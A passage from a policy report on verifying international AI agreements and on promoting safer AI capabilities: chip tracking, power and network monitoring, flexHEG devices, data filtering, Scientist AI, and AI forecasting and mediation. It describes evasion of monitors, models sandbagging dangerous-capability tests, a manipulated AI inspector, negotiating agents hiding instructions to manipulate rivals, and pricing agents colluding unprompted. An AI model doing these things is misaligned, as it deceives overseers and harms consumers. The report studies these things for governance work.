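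The draft treaty would also restrict research that makes algorithms more efficient. This addresses the cause of the erosion, but research is harder to monitor than chips because much of it consists of ideas. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) suggests reviewing the methods used in training runs on monitored chips, and using automated classifiers to look for forbidden research in people's requests to AI models. Researchers could disguise their requests, much as users already trick models into answering questions they should refuse, or use unmonitored chips.

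### The main methods

The development times in this table are Scher and Thiergart's estimates from November 2024. They assume strong political support and an adversary with the resources of a major state.

| Method | Input | Output | Time to develop | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registers and inspections | Declarations, production records and physical counts | Location and owner of declared chips | Under a year | Undeclared chips |
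| Power monitoring | Measurements of electricity use | Whether activity resembles the declared work | Under two years | Operators can disguise their work |
| Network limits | Control over the connections between groups of chips | Evidence that the groups are not training a model together | Under a year | Training may come to need less communication |
| Partly re-running a training run | Code, data and saved copies of the model | Whether the declared run took place | 1–5 years | Needs a data centre that both sides trust |
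| Mechanisms built into or added to chips | Data and instructions passing through the chip | A signed statement about what the chip did | 1–3 years for additions, 2–5 for new chips | Tampering and hidden flaws |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | Testimony from staff | Evidence of a breach | Under a year | Loyal or frightened staff may lie |
| AI inspectors | Confidential code, models and records | A verdict | 1–4 years | Both sides have to trust the AI |

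Baker and colleagues, who interviewed 18 experts, are fairly optimistic about verification. They found a plausible answer to every obstacle they identified and think states could eventually have six largely independent layers of verification. But they expect that violators could get around the technical layers until research makes substantial progress, and engineers have yet to build or stress-test many of the technologies.

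Several mediocre detection methods may together be enough to deter breaches if they fail for different reasons. In the invented model used earlier, a breach stopped being worthwhile once the chance of detection exceeded 50 per cent. Two independent methods that each detect 30 per cent of breaches together detect 1 − 0.7², or 51 per cent. This works only if both methods cover the same kind of breach. For example, a second power meter at a declared data centre would not help detect a hidden one.

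### Finding and counting chips

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) likens a chip register to the International Atomic Energy Agency's accounts of nuclear material. Operators would declare how many chips they have and where. Inspectors would then visit, check the serial numbers of a random sample and install cameras to confirm that nobody removes chips between visits.

New chips are easier to track than existing ones. Only one company makes the extreme-ultraviolet machines used to print the most advanced chips, three make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes nearly all advanced processors. Inspectors could follow each chip from the factory to a registered data centre. If this worked, states would have to search for hidden chips only once, when the agreement began.

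That first search would be difficult. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the research group Epoch AI has linked 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Further work could probably trace many of the rest, but Koopmanschap and Barten expect around a million to remain unaccounted for, a hundred times as many as the hidden chips in the example.

Satellites can help find large clusters. A cluster of 10,000 H100s uses about 10 megawatts of electricity and usually needs cooling towers or large chillers, which look out of place on a small building. A cluster of 1,000 can use the same kind of cooling equipment as a hospital or supermarket, and 100 chips fit in a shipping container. When Joshua Clymer tested software that identifies data centres from satellite images, it found all those above 10 megawatts and missed all four below that.

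The hidden cluster in the example is therefore about as small as current methods can reliably find, and its owner could make it harder to detect by splitting it into two sites of 5,000 chips, each using about 6 megawatts. Improvements in distributed training, which links chips in different places, may soon let the two sites work on one model with little loss. Koopmanschap and Barten think a state might be able to hide 10,000 to 100,000 chips. They also note that the 10-megawatt threshold is based on one public analysis, and intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

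Chips could also report their location. A trusted server sends a chip a message, and the chip signs its reply with a secret key. Signals cannot travel faster than light, so a reply that arrives within 10 milliseconds means the chip is no more than about 1,500 kilometres from the server. Anyone who extracted the key could answer from somewhere else, and Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing chips protect their keys well enough against a major state. They estimate a reliable system would take two to four years.

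Governments can start testing these methods without a treaty. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes using them first to enforce American export controls. It suggests, for example, asking buyers to return particular chips at short notice, which a buyer who had smuggled them elsewhere would struggle to do.

### Checking what known chips are doing

Training and everyday use of a model draw electricity in different patterns, so a power meter can give some indication of what a chip is doing, but a meter alone is easy to fool. Scher and Thiergart estimate that an operator could make training look like ordinary use by slowing it by about 20 per cent, a delay that a determined government would accept. They suggest letting inspectors briefly examine the code while recording the power pattern of approved work. The inspectors would then need to see the code again only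 if the pattern changed.

Engineers have begun to test the idea. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) uses measurements of the current supplied to an Nvidia H200, including recordings of training hidden among declared user requests. This is the right kind of test because a violator would try to hide the training. However, a data centre has thousands of chips running many kinds of work at once, and its operator could study the detector and adapt to it.

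Limiting the connections between chips may be harder to evade. Chips that train a large model together constantly exchange large updates, while chips answering text questions mostly send short pieces of text. Inspectors could allow fast connections within groups of, for example, 128 chips and only slow ones between groups. Each group could still run an existing model, but the groups could not easily combine to train a new one. Scher and Thiergart consider this one of the best options if governments need verification soon, because it uses existing equipment and doesn't require access to code. The limits would hamper permitted uses that involve images or video, and would stop working if developers learned to train models with much less communication between chips.

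Inspectors could also keep evidence of the data that pass through a cluster. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a device that records a cryptographic fingerprint of everything that enters or leaves. The fingerprint is a short code that does not reveal the data but would no longer match if somebody altered them. Inspectors who later ask to see some of the data can therefore confirm that the operator has given them the originals. A small engineering team could probably build a demonstration device in a few months. The device would provide evidence about known clusters but would not help inspectors find hidden ones.

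To check a training run more thoroughly, inspectors can repeat parts of it. The operator saves copies of the model at regular intervals, along with the code and data. Inspectors pick segments of the run at random, repeat the training from the copy saved at the start of each, and check whether the result matches the next copy. Suppose an operator divides a run into 1,000 segments and falsifies 5 per cent of them. Inspectors who repeat 60 segments have a roughly 95 per cent chance (1 − 0.95⁶⁰) of finding at least one false segment, using only 6 per cent of the original computation.

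Repeating segments can show that the declared run happened, but not that the chips did nothing else. To check that, inspectors have to add up all the confirmed work and compare it with what the chips could have done. The comparison is never exact. For example, chips often repeat calculations to save memory, so a run that nominally takes 10²⁵ FLOP may use 1.5 × 10²⁵, and an operator could claim repetitions that never took place. If a tenth of the work done by 100,000 chips is unaccounted for, the operator has as much spare compute as 10,000 hidden chips would provide.

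### Mechanisms built into chips

Some AI chips already have a protected mode, called confidential computing, that keeps data secret from the owner of the machine and can certify which program is running. This could help show that evaluations are authentic. The chip would compute a fingerprint of the model during the evaluation and another after the model's release, and inspectors would compare the two. A match would show that the models are the same, but not that the evaluation was sound. Developers might train a model to do badly on tests of dangerous abilities, and researchers cannot yet reliably rule this out.

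Nvidia designed the protected mode for commercial security and does not claim that it can withstand advanced physical attacks. Petrie and colleagues propose a stronger system called a flexible hardware-enabled guarantee (flexHEG). Each AI chip would sit in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second, simpler processor that monitors everything going in and out. The second processor could combine its records with those from other chips and sign a statement such as "this model took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train", without revealing the exact amount or anything else about the model. If somebody tried to open the enclosure, it would erase the secret keys and could permanently disable the chip.

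The processor could also enforce rules, for instance by halting a training run that had passed the limit. This would prevent breaches, much as segregated ballast tanks did on oil tankers. But the processor could not determine what people do with the results. For example, it could not detect whether someone running a program that searches for security flaws wants to fix them or exploit them.

*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) compares several ways of building such a system. Software and firmware updates would be quickest, but they depend on the limited security of existing chips. An attacker with physical access can sometimes load unauthorised firmware by disturbing a chip's voltage just as it checks the firmware's signature. Adding a device to existing chips would take longer but give more protection, and building the mechanism into new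 chips would be the most secure.

Redesigning the chips would also be the slowest option. Petrie and Aarne estimate that manufacturers would need one to four years to change all the leading designs, and that the previous generation would stay useful for frontier development for another 2.7 to 3.9 years. If manufacturers started in January 2027, the new chips would displace the old ones between late 2030 and the end of 2034. Even then, somebody could keep old chips for secret work. Scher and Thiergart's estimate of two to five years is more optimistic, although it also includes time for the new chips to become common.

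Nobody has a reliable figure for the cost. Petrie and Aarne guess that companies would tolerate a cost increase of 1 to 2 per cent normally, 5 per cent if regulations required it and 20 per cent if their leaders strongly supported the idea. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so 100,000 would cost about $3.1 billion at that price. A 5 per cent increase on the chips alone would be around $160 million.

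### Interviews and AI inspectors

A large secret project needs many people, and any of them might talk. An agreement could give inspectors the right to interview researchers and engineers, preferably in a neutral country, and offer asylum to those who report a breach. These methods need no new technology and can cover promises too vague for a machine to check, such as a commitment to take safety warnings seriously. Baker and colleagues think how well the methods work depends on how many people are involved, how loyal they are and how well they lie. As algorithms improve, forbidden projects will become smaller and fewer people will know about them.

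An AI inspector could examine far more than a state would show to foreign officials. Scher and Thiergart imagine an "evaluations bot" that both sides help to build. It would have full access to a model, run experiments on it and report only whether the model complied with the agreement. The inspected state could monitor what information left the inspection, and the bot would keep no memory of what it had examined.

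Each side would need to know that the other had not secretly trained the AI inspector to favour it or to smuggle out information in its answers. The inspected model might also contain text designed to manipulate the inspector. If one side could choose the questions freely, a long series of truthful yes-or-no answers would gradually reveal the design of the other's model, so the parties would have to agree on a short list of questions in advance. The inspector would also have to be both capable enough to catch a sophisticated developer and trustworthy itself. Developers may not be able to guarantee this until they have solved part of the alignment problem.

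### Why the research has to start early

Governments could begin verifying an agreement with today's technology if they accepted enough intrusion. Inspectors could live at data centres and read the code. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would require operators to switch chips off where nothing else gave enough assurance, and inspectors would check that the chips stayed off. Better technology would let a state reveal less and keep more of its chips working, which could persuade governments to sign an agreement they would otherwise reject.

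The political opportunity for an agreement may come suddenly. Baker and colleagues point to the rapid cooperation that followed the Cuban missile crisis and the attacks of 11 September 2001. Suppose a serious AI incident in 2030 persuades the major powers to accept limits. If engineers start only then, Scher and Thiergart's estimates imply that add-on devices would be ready between 2031 and 2033, and new chips between 2032 and 2035. If they start in 2027, the add-on devices would be ready by 2030 at the latest, and new chips might be. Waiting those three years would also make inspection harder. If the compute needed for a given capability fell threefold each year, it would fall by a factor of 27 over that time, and inspectors would have to find much smaller clusters.

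Some early steps towards verification involve no research. Governments could start tracking chip sales now, because each sale with no recorded destination makes it harder to locate chips later. Developers could protect their models against theft, because inspectors cannot monitor how people use a model once copies have spread. Setting up a data centre that rival states both trust would also take years, since each would want to be sure that the other had not tampered with the chips inside.

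The case for starting early is weaker for methods that depend on how developers currently train AI. Network limits and chips that can run models but not train them could become useless if training methods change. Scher and Thiergart expect re-running and flexHEGs to adapt better, which is a good reason to prioritize them. Scher and Thiergart also warn that verification designed today is unlikely to withstand an attack by a superintelligent system.

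Petrie and colleagues expect some readers to find their proposal premature and others to think it would arrive too late. They reply that the work would be useful either way, because more secure chips also protect models from theft, and even a few trusted devices would let rival states evaluate a model together. In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) recommends that any American government project to build AGI include a team working on verification. The project's leaders could then still turn to an agreement if they found they could not build AGI safely.

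### Secrecy, surveillance and control of the chips

States and companies will worry that inspectors might steal their models. Fingerprints, re-running in a trusted data centre and signed statements from chips can all let inspectors check claims without seeing the underlying information. However, this protection depends on trustworthy equipment. American companies design much of the world's AI hardware, so China would have reason to suspect a hidden flaw. Petrie and colleagues propose publishing the design of the second processor, letting each side inspect it, and taking apart a random sample of finished devices to check that they match the design. This is reasonable for a simple processor but would be much harder for an entire AI chip. Scher and colleagues accept that their agreement would risk leaking sensitive information and consider the risk worth taking.

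The same system could be used to monitor everyone who uses a computer. Baker and colleagues would limit it to activities that involve thousands of advanced chips for several months, which would exclude universities, small companies and private individuals. This is a good initial safeguard, but governments would face pressure to lower the threshold as algorithms improved, and the draft treaty's limit of 16 chips would already affect many small organisations. The parties could reduce the danger by requiring a new decision, with published reasons, each time they extended the monitoring to smaller clusters.

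Whoever can change the chips' rules or withhold a licence could abuse that control even more directly, by shutting down another country's data centres in a dispute. Pakistani officials had a similar fear about American locks for nuclear weapons. Petrie and colleagues suggest requiring several major states to approve any new rule, and designing the part of the device that disables a chip so that it can't be triggered remotely. States could also use the devices only to verify what chips had done, with no power to stop the chips.

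Requiring several signatures would protect the major powers from one another, but it would do less for smaller countries without a vote or for citizens whose governments all wanted the same restriction. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their agreement could help authoritarian governments, although they think uncontrolled AI development would help them more. A system that only verifies is safer in this respect, but the parties would have to enforce the agreement by other means. It also could not stop a dangerous training run before it finished, which would matter most if a single breach could be catastrophic.

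## Restricting some AI capabilities while promoting others

A limit on compute applies to every large model, whatever its purpose. It would stop a company from training a system to invent new AI methods, but it could also stop a laboratory from training one to forecast wars or help negotiate treaties. The philosopher William MacAskill proposes a narrower rule in *International AI projects should promote differential AI development*, a January 2026 research note from Forethought.

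### A narrower restriction

Many proposals would have governments set up a joint project and ban frontier AI development outside it. MacAskill would give the project a monopoly only on training runs that both exceed a compute threshold and aim to build AI that can meaningfully automate AI research or chip design, or that can produce other potentially catastrophic technologies, such as engineered pathogens. Companies could still carry out any other training run.

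He considers automated AI research the most worrying capability because it would speed up progress in all the others. Once AI systems could do all the work of improving AI, each generation might produce the next one sooner. Developers could move quickly from systems that are easy to control to a superintelligence that is hard to control. Governments would have little time to respond to the other technologies that followed, and a developer might turn a small lead into a decisive advantage.

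MacAskill describes two ways to write the rule. One is to require permission for any training run above the threshold. The project would grant permission to trusted companies that accepted oversight and agreed not to improve the automation of AI research. The other is to let companies train without permission but make it illegal to build a system with the forbidden ability. He regards the permission system as more restrictive and the prohibition as riskier. Very few companies can afford such large runs, so the project could test each model at intervals during training or place supervisors inside the company.

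He argues that the rule would not need to define the forbidden ability exactly, because governments enforce laws against financial fraud without listing every form it can take. But courts usually deal with fraud after it has happened, when they can still order compensation. They might be unable to undo the effects of an AI system that had already accelerated research. This favours the permission system, since the project could intervene before a run finished.

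The proposal would also encourage AI capabilities that help people manage the risks of AI. MacAskill's list includes forecasting, policy analysis, ethical deliberation, finding mutually beneficial agreements and teaching decision-makers quickly. He would like AI to become superhuman at these tasks, as it already is at chess, before anyone builds more general or dangerous systems. Governments could pay for this through grants, prizes and advance purchase commitments. Ordinary beneficial uses, such as cancer screening, would simply remain legal.

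### Why companies and other countries might accept it

MacAskill expects industry to oppose this approach less than it would oppose a general ban, because companies could still do advanced research and profit from it. With subsidies and a chance to buy shares in the joint project, some might do better than they do now. He also expects excluded countries to have less reason to race. They would have access to many advanced AI systems, and as these made them richer and better informed, they would have more to lose from a confrontation.

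In the invented model used earlier, a party gains 10 from a breach and faces a penalty of 20 if the others detect it. Under a ban with no permitted substitute, the chance of detection has to exceed 50 per cent to deter a breach. If permitted AI supplies 60 per cent of the gain, a breach adds only 4, and a chance of detection above 20 per cent is enough. However, MacAskill's narrower rule may make detection less likely, because inspectors have to judge what a model can do and what its developer intended, as well as measure computation as they would under a compute limit.

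Both predictions about support are open to doubt. Programming is one of the main things businesses buy AI for and a large part of AI research, so a strict version of the rule could threaten the industry's income almost as much as a general ban. Some governments may also want their own AI industry even if they can use other countries' systems. A Chatham House research paper, *How a surge in defence and dual-use technology investment* (2026), suggests that defence spending and the pursuit of technological sovereignty may soon bring more countries into a race usually described as one between the United States and China. Shared access would therefore probably weaken the motive to race without removing it.

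MacAskill acknowledges two risks. The rule might miss some abilities that are dangerous enough to restrict, and someone might give a permitted model a forbidden ability, for instance by fine-tuning it (training it further on a smaller set of examples). He thinks helpful AI could be worth a small increase in danger, but in his summary for Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026), he says he is uncertain whether the approach is technically feasible.

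### Removing dangerous knowledge from a model

The approach is feasible only if developers can make a model that is good at some things and durably bad at others. The best evidence that they can comes from biology. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed text about topics relevant to biological weapons from the training data, then trained language models from scratch. The models were small. Each had 6.9 billion parameters and was trained on 550 billion tokens, which implies about 2.3 × 10²² FLOP, a little over 2 per cent of the maximum in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues.

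The researchers used another AI model to extract technical terms from 24,453 documents on dual-use biology. A program then flagged any training document containing at least two of them. The stronger version of the filter deleted all the flagged documents, about 8.4 per cent of those in the main stage of training. In the weaker version, a small AI classifier reviewed the documents flagged for the final stage and restored those it judged harmless, which reduced the share deleted at that stage from 9.4 to 5 per cent. The filtering used less than 1 per cent of the compute needed for training.

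The researchers tested the filtered models with multiple-choice questions about biology that is related to weapons but fairly harmless in itself. Many of the questions were easy to guess. Always choosing the longest of the four answers scored 46 per cent, so the researchers removed those that other models could answer from the answer choices alone. They also wrote a harder version in which the model could not compare the answers. The filtered models did no better than chance on this version, and their scores on unrelated subjects did not noticeably fall.

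The researchers then tried to restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning the models for up to 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of text about the relevant biology, which took about 17 hours on two advanced chips. The filtered models resisted this far better than models protected by earlier methods, which usually fail within a few hundred steps. One such method is circuit breaking, which trains a finished model so that dangerous subjects disrupt its internal processing. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia articles undid circuit breaking, but it did not restore the filtered models' missing knowledge.

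| Test | Filtering alone | Circuit breaking alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct questions | Protects | Protects | Protects |
| Fine-tuning on dangerous biology | Protects for up to 10,000 steps | Fails much sooner | Protects |
| Supplying a passage that contains the answer | Fails | Protects | Protects |
| Fine-tuning and supplying a passage | Fails | Fails | Fails |

The failures matter because many AI systems can search the internet, so a filtered model can look up and use a fact it may not know. O'Brien and colleagues also concede that 10,000 steps is not a lot, since anyone able to run a few hundred could probably run thousands more. They think an attacker would find it harder to assemble good training material. The documents and questions used in the experiment cost more than $200,000 to produce.

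Other experiments support the general finding. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that filtering had reduced a model's score on questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from 33.7 to 30.8 per cent, with no significant loss elsewhere. Guessing would score 25 per cent, so the model lost about a third of its advantage over guessing. In January 2026 Neil Rathi and Alec Radford described removing medical knowledge by filtering individual tokens instead of whole documents. Filtering was more effective on larger models, and the largest were as poor at medicine as unfiltered models trained with about one seven-thousandth of the compute.

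Filtering works better for some things a model learns than for others. O'Brien and colleagues found that it did not consistently prevent toxic language or a willingness to help with harmful requests. They suspect it works best for precise knowledge in a small share of documents. This is discouraging for MacAskill's rule, because AI research draws on programming, mathematics and general reasoning, which appear throughout the training data. A developer could remove machine learning papers, but the model might read them later when it needed them.

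### Whether coding, reasoning and AI research can be separated

Models that are good at one intellectual task tend to be good at others. When Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto compared dozens of language models in 2024, a single underlying factor accounted for about 80 per cent of the variation in scores on tests of knowledge, reasoning and programming. The abilities may still be separable. Developers with more money and chips usually improve everything at once, so the scores would rise together even if each ability depended on different training.

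Experiments that train a model on one subject are more informative, and their results are mixed. In 2025, Huan and colleagues examined more than 20 models with extra training in reasoning and found that, for most of those that did well in mathematics, the improvement had not carried over to other subjects. They then trained versions of one model on mathematics alone. Rewarding correct answers also improved its performance in other subjects, while training it to imitate worked solutions often made its general abilities worse.

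Training a model in programming can also improve its mathematics. In *Absolute Zero* (2025), Zhao and colleagues had models invent programming puzzles and learn by solving them. One 7-billion-parameter model's mathematics score rose by 15.2 percentage points, although it had practised no mathematics problems. Other models given more conventional reward-based training in programming gained an average of only 0.65 points. Transfer therefore depends heavily on the training method, and a developer who wanted to keep abilities separate might be able to do so to some extent. Commercial developers usually want transfer, because customers value a model that can apply what it has learned to new problems.

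The link from programming to AI research is more direct. AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, combines general language models with programs that automatically test the code they write. It found a faster way to perform a calculation used in training Google's Gemini models, cutting their training time by 1 per cent. The gain was small, but Google achieved it without training a model specifically to do AI research, using a system that also worked on mathematical problems and the scheduling of data centres.

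A company could therefore comply with a rule about the aim of a training run and still produce a model that automated much of AI research. We can't tell from the filtering experiments whether developers could prevent this, because researchers did not try to make a model that programs well but stays bad at AI research. Until someone tries this, restricting how developers use their models may be more practical. AI research requires experiments, and large experiments require many chips, so an agreement could limit the compute that automated researchers may use. Inspectors could check this in monitored data centres. They would have much less control over open-weight models running elsewhere, although a group without many chips could not test its ideas on large models.

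### Scientist AI

If it is too difficult to remove dangerous abilities from current systems, developers could build a different kind of AI. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Scientist AI" that explains and predicts events without trying to influence them, unlike AI agents, which plan and act to achieve goals. According to the paper, dangerous agency requires a combination of intelligence, the ability to act in the world, and goals. Scientist AI would be highly intelligent but have very little ability to act and no goals.

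The system would combine a "world model", which proposes theories to explain the available data, with an "inference machine", which uses these theories to estimate the probability that a given answer to a question is true. The system would treat human writing as evidence rather than as something to imitate. If its training data contained the sentence "AI will never surpass humans", it would learn that somebody had written this and then consider possible reasons, including that the writer was mistaken or lying.

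Considering several theories matters most when the system acts as a guardrail, checking the actions that an AI agent proposes. Suppose one theory has a 90 per cent probability of being correct and gives an action a 1 per cent chance of causing serious harm. A second theory has a 10 per cent probability and puts the chance of harm at 40 per cent. The overall risk is

0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.049, or 4.9 per cent.

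If the operator tolerates a risk of up to 2 per cent, the guardrail blocks the action. A system that relied only on the likelier theory would have allowed it. This example, which uses invented figures, shows why Bengio and colleagues want the AI to keep track of its uncertainty.

They also expect Scientist AI to become safer with more compute. Its training objective has one correct solution, the probabilities that follow from the evidence, and more compute should bring the system closer to it. Training would still only approximate that solution, so the design would also have to deal with errors.

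In July 2026 LawZero, the nonprofit Yoshua Bengio founded to develop the idea, published a mathematical argument for its safety, summarised in *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026). LawZero argues that the system would have no incentive to manipulate people because its training would never reward it for the consequences of its answers. To cause serious harm, the system would have to be dishonest in a coordinated way across many answers, and under the stated assumptions training is extremely unlikely to produce such a system by accident. The argument does not cover deliberate misuse, honest mistakes or agents built on top of the predictor. LawZero has proposed experiments to test the assumptions.

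No complete Scientist AI was available by late November 2026. LawZero had published theoretical papers and some experiments on other organisations' models, including one in which models of 8 to 32 billion parameters could detect when researchers had disturbed their internal processing. According to TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans*, LawZero began with $30 million and planned to demonstrate its method on open-source models before seeking the resources to work at the frontier. Money for larger work came only in September 2026, when Canada and Germany committed up to C$300 million (LawZero, 2026). TVN24's *Wspólny projekt Kanady i Niemiec. Pomaga jeden z ojców chrzestnych AI* gives the contributions as C$150 million and €100 million. Ministers from both countries cited both technological sovereignty and safety as reasons.

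The benefits people would give up depend on how they used the system. If it replaced agents, it could suggest hypotheses and help design experiments, but people would have to carry out the work, which many companies want AI to do for them. Bengio told Fortune (2026) that the pressure to automate jobs and cut costs is "irresistible". If the system were used as a guardrail, it would be a safety technology, and companies could keep their agents. But Bengio says a guardrail has to be at least as smart as the agent it monitors, so it could be very expensive to build. The danger would also remain wherever an operator chose not to use it.

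Bengio and colleagues explain that someone could also turn Scientist AI into an agent by repeatedly asking it which action would best achieve a goal, carrying out that action and reporting the result. They would rely on security measures and law to prevent this, and Bengio doesn't think a technical solution is enough by itself. They also hope to use Scientist AI to help build superintelligence more safely. That would be a form of automated AI research, so the system would need the ability that MacAskill wants to restrict.

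The proposal could still help with an agreement. Bengio and colleagues see global coordination as the only way out of a race in which each competitor gains by taking risks, and they expect coordination to be easier if countries can get many of AI's benefits more safely. Substitute chemicals played this role under the Montreal Protocol, but chemists had already identified promising replacements for CFCs when the negotiations began.

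In Forethought's appendices, Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt give reasons for and against backing an alternative AI design. Researchers build on whatever already exists, so an early push could have lasting effects. But wealthy companies already support the dominant approach, and competing with them may be very expensive. A new approach could also speed up AI progress in general. Experts also disagree about which design is safest. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt give the example of agents assembled from language models, because their reasoning is relatively easy to read, while Bengio and colleagues want to avoid agents.

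### Narrow and tool-like AI

In *Keep the Future Human*, first published as *Close the Gates*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre (2023) argues that nobody should build AGI, which he describes as a combination of high autonomy, generality and intelligence, until developers can guarantee that it is secure. People could continue to develop AI as a tool, which he thinks could provide most of what they want from the technology.

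A system that predicts protein structures is highly intelligent in a loose sense, but it has only one skill and does nothing until a scientist uses it. A self-driving car is autonomous but cannot write a legal contract. A chatbot that only answers questions is general, but it leaves the decisions and actions to its user. Developers have already built all of these, so tool AI needs no scientific breakthrough. Its users would give up systems that can complete a whole project without supervision.

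The boundary is less clear in practice because each property comes in degrees. Autonomy is also easy to add. A programmer can connect a chatbot to a browser and other programs and have it choose actions until it finishes a task, which may make it an agent without any retraining. Narrow models are harder to convert, since giving a protein predictor internet access does not make it a general planner. They are therefore safer substitutes, but they replace less of what frontier AI can do.

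Bengio and colleagues suggest some intermediate restrictions for agents, such as limiting their knowledge to one field, limiting the actions they can take, and preventing them from planning far ahead. A company could apply these to a customer-service agent without making it much less useful. They would be a greater hindrance to an agent meant to run a long scientific project, which needs broad knowledge and the ability to plan.

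### Forecasting and policy analysis

Some of the abilities MacAskill wants to promote could help governments reach agreements. Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) suggests that AI forecasters with good track records could bring parties' expectations closer together. For example, two governments might disagree about a pause because one expects dangerous AI within three years and the other within thirty. If both trusted the same forecaster, they would disagree less.

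AI forecasting improved quickly in 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, a test in which AI models and people predict future events. The test uses the Brier score, the average squared difference between the probability given and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't). A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always says 50 per cent scores 0.25. In October 2025 the institute reported an adjusted score of 0.101 for the best AI model and 0.081 for superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of accurate predictions. It projected that AI models would match superforecasters in late 2026, with an uncertainty range from December 2025 to January 2028.

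In another contest, the Metaculus Cup of summer 2025, an AI system built by the British company Mantic finished eighth among more than 500 entrants. These contests are real tests of forecasting, because neither the models nor the people could look up the answers. But most of the questions concerned events within a few months. Negotiators would want to know how a rival would respond to a new kind of treaty or when an AI system would become dangerous, and there are few past cases for testing how well a forecaster answers such questions.

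AI systems can also help analyse policy, but their analysis may favour particular countries or kinds of action. In early 2025, researchers at the Center for Strategic and International Studies and Scale AI tested seven models on 400 foreign-policy scenarios. The models differed considerably in how readily they recommended escalation, and they tended to recommend more forceful action to the United States and Britain than to China and Russia. Developers have since replaced these models, but rival governments would still have to test any system they planned to consult together.

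### Mediation and negotiation

The best-known experiment on AI mediation is the "Habermas Machine", which Tessler, Bakker and colleagues at Google DeepMind described in *Science* in October 2024. They named it after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who wrote about how people can reach agreement through fair discussion. Small groups of British participants wrote their opinions on political questions. The AI drafted several statements the group might accept, predicted how each member would rank them, and chose the winner of a simulated vote. Members then criticised the winning statement, and the AI revised it.

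More than 5,700 people took part in the research. In a direct comparison, participants preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators 56 per cent of the time. Their views often moved closer together after the process, and the final statements included minority objections as well as the majority's opinion. However, the human mediators were other participants, not professional diplomats. The groups also only had to agree on wording, without giving up money, territory or weapons, so the experiment is better evidence about finding common ground than about making a deal.

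Vaccaro and colleagues studied bargaining more directly in 2025. People from many countries wrote instructions for AI agents, which then conducted more than 180,000 negotiations with one another. Warm agents generally did better across the main measures, including whether they reached a deal. Dominant agents were especially good at winning a larger share of the gains. Some agents used methods with no close human equivalent, such as hiding instructions in a message to manipulate the other side's AI. An agent negotiating for a government would need protection against this, since one successful message could reveal the government's position.

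AI tools may be most useful when neither side in a negotiation wants to reveal its limits. In the 1963 test-ban talks, the United States eventually came down to seven inspections a year, but the Soviet Union offered no more than three. Suppose the Americans would have accepted five and the Soviets would have allowed six. If both had entered their true limits into a confidential program, it could have shown that a deal was possible without revealing either number. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt hope AI can do this with much more complicated information.

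Confidentiality would not make the parties honest. The Americans might tell the program that they needed seven inspections, hoping for a better deal, and the program would then report that no agreement was possible. In 1983 the economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved that no voluntary procedure can guarantee every worthwhile deal without an outside subsidy when a buyer and a seller each privately know what a deal is worth to them and it is uncertain whether a deal would benefit both. AI could reduce mistakes and save time, but it could not remove the incentive to bluff.

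Some negotiators already use related tools. Walmart tested Pactum's negotiating software with 89 suppliers and reached deals with 64 per cent of them. These were routine contracts with terms that were easy to compare, such as prices and payment dates. In 2020 United Nations mediators used software to consult hundreds of people at once in Yemen and Libya and to sort their written answers. The software helped the mediators learn what the public wanted, but it did not bargain for the warring parties.

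An arms or AI treaty is a much harder case. Diplomats have to satisfy legislatures, armed forces and allies, and they may keep talking for reasons other than reaching an agreement. They would also hesitate to reveal the most they would concede to software that a rival might have compromised. Experiments in which strangers discuss politics, or AI agents bargain over imaginary goods, provide little evidence about whether governments would trust these tools or follow their advice.

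### Collusion, extortion and premature commitments

Better tools for agreement help whoever uses them, including people whose agreement would harm everyone else. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt warn that a small group could use these tools to gain power and keep it. Companies might also use them to fix prices. In a 2024 experiment by Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, AI agents that set prices for competing firms quickly reached prices above the competitive level, although nobody had told them to collude. Small changes in the wording of their instructions affected how high prices rose.

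Tools that make commitments more credible could also make threats more credible. A state could program a system to carry out a cyberattack automatically unless its rival made a concession, and the rival would be more likely to believe the threat because no official could back down at the last moment. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt fear that this could lead to a race in which each party tries to commit to its threats first. They also worry that humanity could bind itself to a decision before it understands the consequences. The Montreal Protocol's parties were able to restrict HFCs after promoting them because they had kept a procedure for changing the rules. A treaty enforced automatically by AI might lack such a procedure.

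Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt nevertheless favour developing tools for coordination, because a failure to coordinate on AI could be catastrophic. MacAskill adds that a rival's access to some of these tools can be good. An AI that finds mutually beneficial treaties is useful to the United States even when the other side also uses it. This is a good argument for tools that only suggest agreements, since each party can still refuse. It is a much weaker argument for tools that enforce threats, and it does not address harm to people outside the agreement, such as the customers of companies that fix prices.

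Governments could broadly support AI tools for forecasting and mediation while keeping people in control of any system that can carry out a threat. They could give automated commitments an expiry date, so that the parties would have to renew them. They could also require companies to record the messages their AI negotiating agents exchange, so that competition authorities could check for collusion. These precautions would work better inside a country with effective courts than between rival states, where either side could secretly build a commitment tool without the restrictions.

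## Defensive technology in cybersecurity, cryptography and biology

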